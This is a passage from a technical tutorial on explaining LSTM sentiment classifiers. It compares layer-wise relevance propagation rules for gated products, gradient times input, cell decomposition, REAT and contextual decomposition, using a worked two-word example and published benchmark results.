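The stabiliser also absorbs a fraction $\epsilon/(|z_j|+\epsilon)$ of the relevance that unit $j$ receives. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the usual setting in the SST experiments, a unit with the value 1 loses about 0.1% of its relevance, and a unit with the value 0.01 loses about 9%. A larger stabiliser therefore removes relevance mainly from units whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel, leaving only the most prominent contributions.

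The formula that Arras and colleagues printed in 2017 differs slightly in that it returns the stabiliser's share to the inputs in equal parts, so only the biases absorb relevance. An optional setting returns the biases' share in the same way. The word relevances then add up exactly to the score, but even an input of zero receives part of the bias. This setting was slightly worse at identifying influential words, so Arras and colleagues recommended leaving it off.

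A gap between the score and the sum of the word relevances is therefore normal. To check whether it comes from the biases or from a programming error, one can set every bias in the network to zero and see whether the two numbers match, as in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

An activation function such as $\tanh$ has one input and one output, so LRP passes the relevance through it unchanged.

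### Unrolling the LSTM

These rules require a network without loops. Unrolling an LSTM, which means writing out a separate copy of its equations for each word, removes its loops. For a 20-word sentence, the result is a deep network of 20 connected copies that share the same weights and each take one word as input.

1. The score of the target class gets itself as relevance, $f_c(x)$. The scores of the other classes get zero.
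2. The epsilon rule divides this relevance among the entries of the last hidden state $h_T$. Ignoring the stabiliser, entry $d$ receives $w_{c,d}\,h_{T,d}$ and the output bias keeps $b_c$.
3. Each entry of $h_T$ is the product of an output gate and $\tanh(c_T)$. Whatever relevance the product rule gives to $\tanh(c_T)$ moves unchanged to the cell state $c_T$.
4. The cell state is a sum of two terms, $f_T \odot c_{T-1}$ and $i_T \odot g_T$. The epsilon rule divides its relevance between them.
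5. Both terms are products, so the product rule applies again and sends relevance to the old cell state $c_{T-1}$, to the signal $g_T$, and possibly to the gates.
6. The relevance of $g_T$ passes through its $\tanh$. The epsilon rule then divides it among the word vector $x_T$, the previous hidden state $h_{T-1}$ and the bias $b_g$.

Once the last word has received the relevance that came through the signal, the procedure moves to the previous word. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) points out that the cell state $c_{T-1}$ receives relevance by two routes, from $h_T$ through $c_T$ and from $h_{T-1}$. In a bidirectional LSTM, each half has its own backward pass, and a word's relevance is the sum of what it receives in both.

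### Four rules for a product

The epsilon rule works for sums because each term contributes a definite part of the total. In the two-word example, multiplying the forget gate of 0.25 by the old cell state of 0.40 gives 0.10, but as with any product, neither factor accounts for a particular portion of the result.

Using ordinary gradients to redistribute relevance would double the total at every gate. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so multiplying each factor by its derivative gives both of them the full value of the product. Arras and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier comparison of explanation methods, which used ordinary gradients at the products when it applied LRP to recurrent networks. They regard its results for those networks as inconclusive.

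Write $a_{\text{gate}}$ and $a_{\text{sig}}$ for the values of the gate and the signal, and $R_p$ for the relevance of their product. Four rules have been in use:

| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{a_{\text{gate}}}{a_{\text{gate}}+a_{\text{sig}}}R_p$ | $\dfrac{a_{\text{sig}}}{a_{\text{gate}}+a_{\text{sig}}}R_p$ |
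| Absolute-value | $\dfrac{\lvert a_{\text{gate}}\rvert}{\lvert a_{\text{gate}}\rvert+\lvert a_{\text{sig}}\rvert}R_p$ | $\dfrac{\lvert a_{\text{sig}}\rvert}{\lvert a_{\text{gate}}\rvert+\lvert a_{\text{sig}}\rvert}R_p$ |
| Equal split | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ |

Arras and colleagues proposed the signal-take-all rule in 2017. It also covers the GRU, where the gate can be one minus a sigmoid. The proportional rule comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which used LRP to measure how much each word contributes to the hidden states of a translation network. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used the proportional rule in their 2018 work on reinforcement learning, where they proposed the equal split. Arras and colleagues included the absolute-value rule, a variant of the proportional rule, in their 2019 comparison.

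Under signal-take-all, a gate never receives relevance, so it acts like a weight that changes from word to word. The cell update becomes a weighted sum of $c_{t-1}$ and $g_t$ with the weights $f_t$ and $i_t$, and the epsilon rule applies directly. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) describe their version of LRP in these terms in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*. They adopted it because earlier work suggested that LRP does not work well on LSTMs when the gates receive relevance.

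All four rules conserve relevance at the product, apart from the effect of the stabiliser that the proportional and absolute-value rules add to their denominators, so conservation does not help in choosing between them.

### The rules on the two-word example

In the two-word example, the backward pass starts at the cell state $c_2 = 0.10 - 0.72 = -0.62$. With no stabiliser, the epsilon rule assigns 0.10 to the product $f_2 c_1$ and −0.72 to the product $i_2 g_2$.

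Under signal-take-all, the 0.10 goes to $c_1$ and then to the signal of "charming", while the −0.72 goes to the signal of "tedious". These two word scores add up to −0.62.

The other rules send part of the 0.10 to the forget gate $f_2$. Since this gate depends only on "tedious", that word receives the gate's share. An equal split gives "charming" 0.05 and "tedious" −0.72 + 0.05 = −0.67. The proportional rule divides the 0.10 in the ratio 0.25 to 0.40, which gives "tedious" roughly 0.04 of it.

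| Rule | "charming" | "tedious" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.10 | −0.72 | −0.62 |
| Proportional | 0.06 | −0.68 | −0.62 |
| Absolute-value | 0.06 | −0.68 | −0.62 |
| Equal split | 0.05 | −0.67 | −0.62 |

"Tedious" shrank the memory of "charming" from 0.40 to 0.10, and signal-take-all assigns it no relevance for this. The other three rules do worse. They base the forget gate's share on the quarter of the praise that remained in the memory, not on the three quarters that "tedious" removed. Because what remained is positive, the gate's share is positive too, and "tedious" looks slightly less negative than it would if its gate were ignored.

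The proportional rule has another problem, which is not visible in the final scores. At the product $i_2 g_2$ the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.8, so the denominator, their sum, is only 0.1. The gate receives 9 × (−0.72) = −6.48 and the signal receives −8 × (−0.72) = 5.76. Here both amounts return to "tedious" and cancel, leaving −0.72. In a full LSTM the gate and the signal combine the current word with the previous hidden state in different ways, so large amounts of opposite sign would spread over different words.

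A stabiliser limits the damage but absorbs a lot of relevance. In the SST experiments, Arras and colleagues needed $\epsilon = 0.2$ to keep the proportional rule numerically stable, 200 times the value they used for the other rules. In the example, this setting would give the gate −2.16 and the signal 1.92. These sum to −0.24, a third of the original −0.72, and the stabiliser would absorb the rest.

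Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation, but the result depends on whether one takes them before or after squashing. After squashing, the input gate and signal of "tedious" have absolute values of 0.9 and 0.8, so the gate gets 53% of the relevance. Before squashing, the absolute values are 2.20 and 1.10, so the gate would get 67%.

The experimental evidence on standard LSTMs favours signal-take-all. When Arras and colleagues deleted words from SST sentences in order of relevance, the orders produced by the other three rules were barely better than a random one.

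### The deep Taylor argument

In 2019 Arras and colleagues added a mathematical argument for signal-take-all, based on deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats a unit's relevance as a function of the values below it and approximates that function using its slopes.

Let $z_{\text{gate}}$ and $z_{\text{sig}}$ now be the inputs to the sigmoid and the $\tanh$, before squashing. The argument starts from a simplified model of the relevance that the product receives:

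$$\hat{R}_p(z_{\text{gate}}, z_{\text{sig}}) = \sigma(z_{\text{gate}})\,\tanh(z_{\text{sig}})\,c$$

The factor $c$ stands for everything that happens higher up in the network. The model treats it as a constant, chosen so that $\hat{R}_p$ equals the actual relevance at the actual input. This is a reasonable approximation when relevance arrives through the epsilon rule, because that rule gives a unit its own value times another factor. It isn't exact, because a different input would also change what happens in those higher layers.

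The next step is to find a root, a point at which the relevance is zero. All of the relevance must then come from the difference between the root and the actual input. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where $\tanh(z_{\text{sig}}) = 0$, that is, where $z_{\text{sig}} = 0$. The nearest such point keeps the gate's input unchanged and sets only the signal's input to zero.

A first-order Taylor expansion around a root $(\tilde{z}_{\text{gate}}, \tilde{z}_{\text{sig}})$ has one term for each factor:

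$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{gate}} &= \sigma'(\tilde{z}_{\text{gate}})\,\tanh(\tilde{z}_{\text{sig}})\,c\,(z_{\text{gate}} - \tilde{z}_{\text{gate}})\\
R_{\text{sig}} &= \sigma(\tilde{z}_{\text{gate}})\,\tanh'(\tilde{z}_{\text{sig}})\,c\,(z_{\text{sig}} - \tilde{z}_{\text{sig}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term is zero at every root because it contains $\tanh(0)$. The signal's term at the nearest root simplifies to $\sigma(z_{\text{gate}})\,c\,z_{\text{sig}}$ because the slope of $\tanh$ at zero is 1.

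The relevance to be passed down differs slightly from this, with $\tanh(z_{\text{sig}})$ in place of $z_{\text{sig}}$. The two are close for weak signals but differ more as the $\tanh$ saturates. For "tedious", with $z_{\text{sig}} = -1.10$ and $c = 1$, the first-order term is 0.9 × (−1.10) = −0.99, but the product is 0.9 × tanh(−1.10) = −0.72. Signal-take-all passes down −0.72, which keeps the total correct but departs from the Taylor formula. If the signal used a ReLU or no squashing function, the two numbers would agree exactly. They also agree at the forget gate, where the signal is the old cell state and enters the product without a $\tanh$.

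The conclusion depends heavily on the reference point. Setting the signal to zero measures how the product would change if there were nothing to pass through the gate. One could instead compare the product with its value when the gate is fully open. In the example, the forget gate would then account for (0.25 − 1) × 0.40 = −0.30, which is the reduction that signal-take-all leaves out. Deep Taylor decomposition does not use an open gate as the reference, because the product is then 0.40 and a root requires it to be zero. Signal-take-all follows from a consistent choice of reference, but another choice could still answer a reader's question better.

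The rule also depends on the shape of the functions. If the signal also came from a sigmoid, the product would not be zero at any finite input, and the gate and signal would play the same role. Arras and colleagues accept that such networks need a different rule.

### What a gate contributes

The original, more informal argument for signal-take-all was that LSTM gates control the flow of information rather than supply it. Arras and colleagues add that the rule still takes the gate's value into account, because the gate has already scaled the signal in the forward pass, and the size of that product determines how much relevance the product receives.

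In the two-word example, "charming" gets a relevance of 0.10 with the forget gate at 0.25. If the gate were fully open, "charming" would get 0.40 and the score would be 0.40 − 0.72 = −0.32. The relevance of "charming" therefore reflects the gate, and over many steps the same scaling shrinks the relevance of early words. But "tedious" gets −0.72 in both cases, because the rule assigns no relevance to a word for setting the gate.

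Signal-take-all leaves out the effect of the gates, which is clearest for a word that acts only through them. If "tedious" is replaced with a word that has the same forget gate of 0.25 but a signal of zero, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 when the network reads the new word. Signal-take-all gives "charming" a relevance of 0.10 and the new word zero. Measuring relevance by removing the word would give it −0.30. An equal split between gate and signal gives it 0.05, which is positive even though the word removed most of the positive score.

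Under signal-take-all, a word can receive relevance only through its signal. Arras and colleagues find relevance on negators such as "not" in their SST heatmaps, so the network must be writing something into its memory at those words. A word with no relevance may still have had a large effect on the gates.

How much this matters depends on what a trained network stores in its gates. Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all became less accurate on simple arithmetic when they gave the LSTM more memory cells, and they suspect that the larger networks stored some of the numbers in their gates. They also describe a small game in which rewards count only after the player picks up a moneybag. The LSTM registered the moneybag through an input gate. Signal-take-all gave the pickup no relevance, while the proportional rule and the equal split both gave it some.

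However, the LSTM in the game differed from a standard one in that its signal depended only on the current input and its input gate only on earlier outputs. Earlier events could therefore influence a later step's signal only through a gate, so a rule that assigns no relevance to gates could not capture that influence. The signal was also a sigmoid, which the deep Taylor argument does not cover. In a standard LSTM, earlier words also feed into the signal, so the rule can assign them relevance through it.

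The simplified design is one possible remedy, since it prevents the current word from setting its own gates. Arras and colleagues note that the simpler network may need more memory cells to do the same work. It would also have to be trained from scratch, and its explanations would not apply to an existing sentiment classifier.

The same question arises in other architectures. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) uses a network for brain scans that computes the weight of each image region from the product of a signal branch and a gate branch. The paper rejects signal-take-all because both branches help determine the weight, and divides the relevance according to the absolute values of their outputs. *MambaLRP* (2024) splits the relevance equally at the gates of state-space models, another kind of network for sequences.

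In transformers, the nearest equivalent of a gate is an attention weight, which sets how much of one word's representation passes to another. One version of LRP treats these weights as constants, which amounts to signal-take-all. Another version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the representations. In 2025, Arras and colleagues compared the two on sentences where the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so the subject was the correct evidence. They scored each explanation as one divided by the subject's rank, so the score is 1 if the subject ranks first.

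| Model | Attention weights constant | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 |

They could not explain why the better method differed between model families with such similar components. The comparison doesn't isolate the product rule, because AttnLRP also has to pass relevance back through the softmax that produces the attention weights. But the results make it unlikely that one product rule is best for every network, and signal-take-all's success on standard LSTMs doesn't guarantee that it will work well on other designs.

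### When LRP equals gradient times input

LRP using the epsilon rule with no stabiliser agrees with gradient times input if the network's only nonlinear operations are ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Some papers have described the two methods as the same, but Arras and colleagues reject this for LSTMs.

The reason is easiest to see one operation at a time. Write $\delta_j$ for the gradient of the score with respect to unit $j$, and suppose that the unit's relevance is gradient times value, $R_j = \delta_j z_j$. For a weighted sum, the chain rule gives

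$$R_i = z_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$. Weighted sums therefore make no difference between the methods.

Gradient times input and LRP can give different results at an activation function with input $z$ and output $g(z)$. Gradient times input uses the function's slope at $z$, while LRP passes the relevance on unchanged, which amounts to using the ratio $g(z)/z$ as the slope. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. For a $\tanh$ they differ. The signal of "tedious" has $z = -1.10$ and $g(z) = -0.8$, so the slope is 0.36 and the ratio is 0.73.

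The ratio is the average slope between zero and $z$, so LRP does not lose relevance when a signal saturates. With the input gate fixed at 0.9, the slope at $z$ (0.36) gives the signal a relevance of −0.36, and the ratio (0.73) gives it −0.72. The Taylor expansion, which uses the slope of 1 at the root, gives −0.99. The three values differ only because each method measures the slope at a different part of the curve.

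Gradient times input and LRP also treat products differently. Gradient times input lets the score vary through the gates, and in the two-word example this adds −0.16 for the input gate of "tedious" and −0.08 for its forget gate. LRP's signal-take-all rule holds both gates fixed, so it leaves these amounts out. The −0.60 from gradient times input and the −0.72 from LRP are therefore similar partly by coincidence, because gradient times input underestimates the saturated signal but adds −0.24 for the gates.

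Eberle and colleagues appear to have been the first, in 2023, to compute LRP by changing the network so that these differences disappear. Arras and colleagues later gave a full set of proofs that LRP is gradient times input on such a modified network, in which every gate is a constant and every activation function is a straight line through zero with the fixed slope $g(z)/z$. The modified network gives the same score for the sentence being explained, but its gradients are different. Arras and colleagues also extended the approach to the equal split by holding half of each product constant. A programmer can make these changes in a few lines and then use standard gradient software.

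This formulation also shows where stabilisers are needed. The epsilon rule divides by $z_j$, but under signal-take-all the relevance $R_j$ contains $z_j$ as a factor, so the two cancel and the modified network never performs the division. The proportional rule divides by the sum of gate and signal, which is not a factor of the relevance, so it can produce very large values when gate and signal nearly cancel.

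LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per sentence and target class, and its running time grows linearly with sentence length. The backward pass also yields a relevance for each hidden unit. Repeating it gives the same result because it uses no random sampling. For AttnLRP, computing relevance through the modified gradients took half to two thirds as long as an existing toolbox, depending on the model and the hardware.

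### The words that support "very positive"

Arras and colleagues also used LRP with signal-take-all in their 2017 ranking of all words in the SST test sentences by relevance for "very positive". The table gives the ten words at each end, with the top ten from sensitivity analysis for comparison:

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Highest LRP relevance | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly |
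| Lowest LRP relevance | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, lacking, trying, nonsense |
| Highest sensitivity | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting |

Unlike sensitivity analysis, LRP puts mostly praise at the top and mostly criticism at the bottom.

The lists are weaker evidence of whether LRP describes the network correctly. They look plausible because they match what readers think of the words. "Wall" and "screen" don't express praise, but a classifier that mislabels more than half of the test sentences may have relied on them. "Shame" is also doubtful, because in the erasure study by Li and colleagues it caused a similar network to err when it described a film's story rather than its quality. The lists also contain only the most extreme values from thousands of words, so they may not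 show how the method typically scores a word in an ordinary sentence.

Signed scores are more informative about individual mistakes. One test sentence mentions names to remember "in order to avoid them in the future". Its correct label is "very negative", but the network predicted "positive". With "very negative" as the target, LRP gave negative relevance to "remember" and "future", which suggests these words pushed the prediction away from the correct class.

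## Decomposing the network's forward computation

LRP divides the score among the words after the network has computed it. Other methods follow the computation in reading order and track what each word adds to the network's memory. They use the LSTM's equations and the values from an ordinary run, so they don't need gradients or altered sentences. The simpler ones give each word one number. Contextual decomposition (CD) can also score phrases, and it separates the joint effect of two words from what each contributes alone.

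### Changes in the cell state

One way to credit a word is to compare the memory before and after the network reads it. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, did this for LSTM classifiers. The final hidden state is $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$, and $\tanh(c_T)$ equals the sum of its changes from step to step:

$$\tanh(c_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\tanh(c_t)-\tanh(c_{t-1})\big]$$

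This is a telescoping sum: each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last one remains. Multiplying each change by the last output gate and the output weights gives every word a relevance:

$$R_t = w_c^{\top}\big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_t)-\tanh(c_{t-1})]\big)$$

The relevances add up to the class score, apart from the output layer's bias. Murdoch and Szlam report $e^{R_t}$ instead of $R_t$ because the softmax exponentiates the scores. A word with value 2 doubles the exponentiated class score, and a word with value 1 leaves it unchanged.

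The two-word example has no output gate or final $\tanh$, so the relevances are the changes in the cell state. "Charming" gets 0.40 and "tedious" gets −0.62 − 0.40 = −1.02. The relevance of "charming" includes everything it added to the cell, and the later erasure of most of that amount counts toward the relevance of "tedious".

This can be misleading in a long review. If a forget gate clears the cell halfway through, the early words keep their scores even though their contributions to the cell are gone, and the word at which the gate closed gets a large score that cancels all of theirs. Murdoch and Szlam found that the method often gave high scores to unimportant words.

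Their remedy is to discount each word by the forget gates that come after it. Applying the cell update repeatedly gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

where $e_t$ is the part of word $t$'s contribution that survives to the end. To get through the final $\tanh$, they again take differences of partial sums:

$$R_t = w_c^{\top}\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} e_k\Big)-\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} e_k\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

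This variant, cell decomposition, gives "charming" 0.10 and "tedious" −0.72, the same as LRP with the signal-take-all rule. The two methods agree here because the example is simple. In a real LSTM, the signal $g_t$ also depends on the previous hidden state. LRP passes part of the relevance back through that state to earlier words, while cell decomposition assigns all of it to word $t$.

Cell decomposition also favours early words when the $\tanh$ saturates. If two words each leave 1 in the cell, the first gets $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the second gets $\tanh(2) - \tanh(1) = 0.20$, solely because it is added later.

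### From word scores to phrase rules

Murdoch and Szlam tested their scores by using them to replace the LSTM with a list of phrases. For a two-class task, they multiplied the exponentiated scores of the words in a phrase, averaged the product over all its occurrences, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. A high ratio means the phrase consistently favours the first class. To avoid scoring every possible phrase, they considered only runs of consecutive words whose exponentiated scores were all above 1.1.

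The resulting classifier goes down the list from the highest-scoring phrase, stops at the first one that occurs in the review, and predicts the class from that phrase alone. For SST, the list included the positive phrases "riveting documentary" and "is a real charmer" and the negative phrases "pretentious mess" and "never catches fire".

| Classifier | Yelp accuracy | SST accuracy (two classes) |
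|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Rules from plain cell differences | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

Discounting by the forget gates helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words, but not on the short sentences of SST. This fits the explanation that plain differences become inaccurate when there is a lot to forget. Both kinds of rules did much better than rules from gradients. Murdoch and Szlam found the same ranking on a question-answering task about films, where accuracy was 80.1% for the LSTM and 74.3% for the cell-decomposition rules.

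The table compares each classifier with the correct labels, not with the LSTM, so it is only indirect evidence that the rules describe the LSTM. The LSTM's accuracy is 87.3% and the rules' is 76.2%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 11% to 36.5% of the SST sentences. The rules also did worse than a word-counting classifier, whose accuracy the paper quotes as 82.6%.

Some of the errors occur because the rules ignore context. They classified a review as negative because of the word "mess", although the full phrase was "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". They classified a sentence as positive because of "gets the job done", although it went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM classified both sentences correctly, so it must have used more than the word "mess" or the phrase "gets the job done".

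### Tracking the hidden state instead

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, applied the same idea to the hidden state, which makes it usable for networks without a memory cell. Their method, REAT, assumes that each step keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old hidden state and adds something new:

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t$$

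The relevance of a word is what it added, reduced by everything the network forgets later:

$$R_t = w_c^{\top}\big(A_t \odot \tilde{h}_t\big), \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

Here $A_t$ is the product of all later fractions, from $\alpha_{t+1}$ to $\alpha_T$, and equals 1 for the last word. Because the method subtracts $\alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$ instead of all of $h_{t-1}$, if the network forgets part of an earlier word at step $t$, this lowers the earlier word's relevance rather than word $t$'s.

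For a GRU the formula is exact, and $\alpha_t$ is the gate that sets how much of the old state carries over. A bidirectional GRU needs one calculation per direction. An LSTM follows the update rule only approximately, because its hidden state is a squashed copy of the cell. Du and colleagues ignore the squashing and use $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. Putting this into the formula cancels every output gate except the last:

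$$R_t = w_c^{\top}\Big(o_T \odot \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot [\tanh(c_t) - f_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})]\Big)$$

For LSTMs, REAT is therefore very close to cell decomposition, but it applies the forget gates after the $\tanh$, while Murdoch and Szlam apply them before it. The two methods give the same result when there is no $\tanh$, as in the two-word example, where REAT again gives 0.10 and −0.72.

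The relevances add up to $w_c^{\top} h_T$ for any values of $\alpha_t$, because the intermediate hidden states cancel. So a correct total is not evidence that the approximation for LSTMs is good.

Du and colleagues also define a relevance for a phrase that runs from word $q$ to word $r$:

$$R_{q..r} = w_c^{\top}\big(A_r \odot h_r - A_{q-1} \odot h_{q-1}\big)$$

The motivating example is "not dislike", where "not" reverses the effect of "dislike". But the same cancellation makes the phrase's relevance equal to the sum of its words' relevances. The reversal can therefore appear only as a change in what "dislike" adds to the hidden state when it follows "not", and the result doesn't separate that change from the word's own contribution.

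In their main test, Du and colleagues took 142 SST texts, each with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher relevance and measured how much the probability of the target class fell. A larger fall suggests that the method found the part the network relied on.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
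| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Plain differences, $h_t - h_{t-1}$ | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

Accounting for forgetting improved the result for all three networks. The advantage over gradient times input is clear for the LSTM but tiny for the GRU, even though the formula is exact for the GRU. With only 142 texts, a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

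They also used texts that contain both a positive and a negative adjective, 78 from SST and 99 from Yelp, and checked whether the positive one got the higher relevance for the class "positive". REAT passed in 84% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, and ranked first or joint first in five of the six network-dataset combinations. This tests plausibility, since a network may process an adjective incorrectly. It also puts the length of the gradient at a disadvantage, because length has no sign, and this method passed in only 27% to 58% of cases.

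REAT helped trace an error. An LSTM classified a review as negative with 99.97% confidence, although the review called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". REAT attributed most of this prediction to "terribly". In other sentences, both "terrible" and "terribly" consistently counted against the positive class, so the network seems to have treated the intensifier as a form of "terrible". Du and colleagues suggest that this happened because they kept the word vectors fixed during training on SST and the training data had few examples of "terribly".

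### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues designed CD to show how words combine. The user chooses a phrase, which may be a single word, and CD splits every state of the LSTM into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone. The $\gamma$ part contains everything else, including the phrase's interactions with other words. All four parts start at zero, and after the last word the phrase's score is $w_c^{\top}\beta_T$. Keeping the two parts separate as they pass through the gates is difficult and takes three operations at each step.

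**Splitting the activation functions.** The input gate applies a sigmoid to a sum of four terms:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i\beta_{t-1} + W_i\gamma_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$

CD needs to know how much of the gate's value is due to each term. It adds the terms one at a time, records how much each one changes the output of the function, and averages over the possible orders. For two terms inside a $\tanh$, the share of $y_1$ is

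$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both terms are 1, each gets 0.48, instead of the 0.76 and 0.20 that a fixed order would give. This is the Shapley value calculation, applied to the terms inside one function rather than to the words of a sentence. With at most four terms there are at most 24 orders, so the computation stays small.

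Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first, which leaves at most six orders. A gate's bias then gets the share $\sigma(b)$, whatever the other terms are. This share includes the 0.5 that a sigmoid returns when its input is zero.

Once the gate and the signal are both written as sums, CD can multiply out their product and assign each term to the phrase or to other words. The table shows the rule for $i_t \odot g_t$. The current word's terms are assigned to the phrase if the word belongs to it, and to other words otherwise.

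| | Signal from the phrase | Signal from the bias | Signal from other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate from the phrase** | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
| **Gate from the bias** | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| **Gate from other words** | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |

A product of two biases goes to $\gamma$ because no word is involved. For a step inside the phrase, the pieces that go to $\beta$ are

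$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^u ={}& [L_\sigma(U_i x_t) + L_\sigma(W_i\beta_{t-1})] \odot [L_{\tanh}(U_g x_t) + L_{\tanh}(W_g\beta_{t-1}) + L_{\tanh}(b_g)]\\
&+ L_\sigma(b_i) \odot [L_{\tanh}(U_g x_t) + L_{\tanh}(W_g\beta_{t-1})]
\end{aligned}
$$

The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, which CD has already split. The phrase keeps its own memory as far as the phrase itself and the bias hold the gate open:

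$$\beta_t^f = [L_\sigma(U_f x_t) + L_\sigma(W_f\beta_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(b_f)] \odot \beta_{t-1}^c$$

The new cell state $c_t$ is the sum of $\beta_t^c = \beta_t^f + \beta_t^u$ and $\gamma_t^c = c_t - \beta_t^c$. At steps outside the phrase, products containing the $x_t$ terms count toward $\gamma_t^c$ instead of $\beta_t^f$ or $\beta_t^u$.

**Passing the result to the hidden state.** CD splits the final $\tanh$ with the two-term formula and multiplies both shares by the complete output gate:

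$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

Murdoch and colleagues tried splitting the output gate as well, but this did not improve the results. Because they left it whole, other words can still affect $\beta_t$ through $o_t$.

### The interaction in the two-word example

If the phrase is "charming", it adds 0.40 to the cell, all of which belongs to $\beta$. At the second step the forget gate is 0.25. The bias contributes 0.5, the sigmoid's value at zero, and "tedious" contributes −0.25. Therefore 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 stays in $\beta$, and −0.25 × 0.40 = −0.10 goes to $\gamma$ because it depends on both words.

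With "tedious" as the phrase, $\beta$ is −0.72. The 0.10 that survives from "charming" goes to $\gamma$. With both words as the phrase, $\beta$ is the whole score of −0.62. The interaction is the score of the two words together minus their separate scores:

$$-0.62 - 0.20 - (-0.72) = -0.10$$

Occlusion counted the same interaction in both words' scores, and Shapley values with zeroed words split it equally between them. CD includes it in neither score. The scores of 0.20 and −0.72 match the network's outputs when the other word's vector is zero, because a zeroed word leaves the gate at the same neutral value of 0.5.

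The size of the interaction depends on this neutral value. The forget gate removed 0.30 in total, but CD attributes 0.20 of that to the bias and counts only the remaining 0.10 as interaction. If the neutral value were a fully open gate, all 0.30 would count as interaction.

Murdoch and colleagues used the same subtraction to look for negation in LSTMs trained on SST. Word-by-word methods cannot do this, because they score a phrase as the sum of its word scores, so the interaction is always zero.

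CD needs more computation than the simpler decompositions because the split into $\beta$ and $\gamma$ differs for every phrase. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) estimate in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* that scoring one phrase takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Scoring each word of a 20-word sentence therefore takes 20 passes, and scoring every run of consecutive words takes 210. Cell decomposition and REAT score all words from a single forward pass. However, one CD pass covers all classes because $\beta_T$ does not depend on the target class, while LRP needs a separate backward pass for each class.

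### Choosing which interactions count

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) argue in *Analysing Neural Language Models* that choosing to assign every joint effect to $\gamma$ loses relevant information. They studied how an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word, picks a singular or plural verb. Only the subject determines the correct form, but the words between it and the verb determine when the verb is due. If those words open a gate that releases information about the subject, the original rules assign the result to $\gamma$ instead of to the subject.

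Their generalised version lets the user choose which products belong to the phrase. In their main setting, a product belongs to the phrase only when its signal comes from the phrase, regardless of which words set the gate. They took this distinction between signal and gate from the signal-take-all rule of Arras and colleagues.

In the two-word example, the −0.10 then moves into the score of "charming", and no interaction is left:

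| Method | "charming" | "tedious" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cell differences | 0.40 | −1.02 | none |
| Cell decomposition, REAT | 0.10 | −0.72 | none |
| CD | 0.20 | −0.72 | −0.10 |
| Generalised CD, main setting | 0.10 | −0.72 | 0 |

Each row adds up to −0.62. The generalised version gives the same word scores as signal-take-all, and neither method gives "tedious" any credit for closing the gate on "charming".

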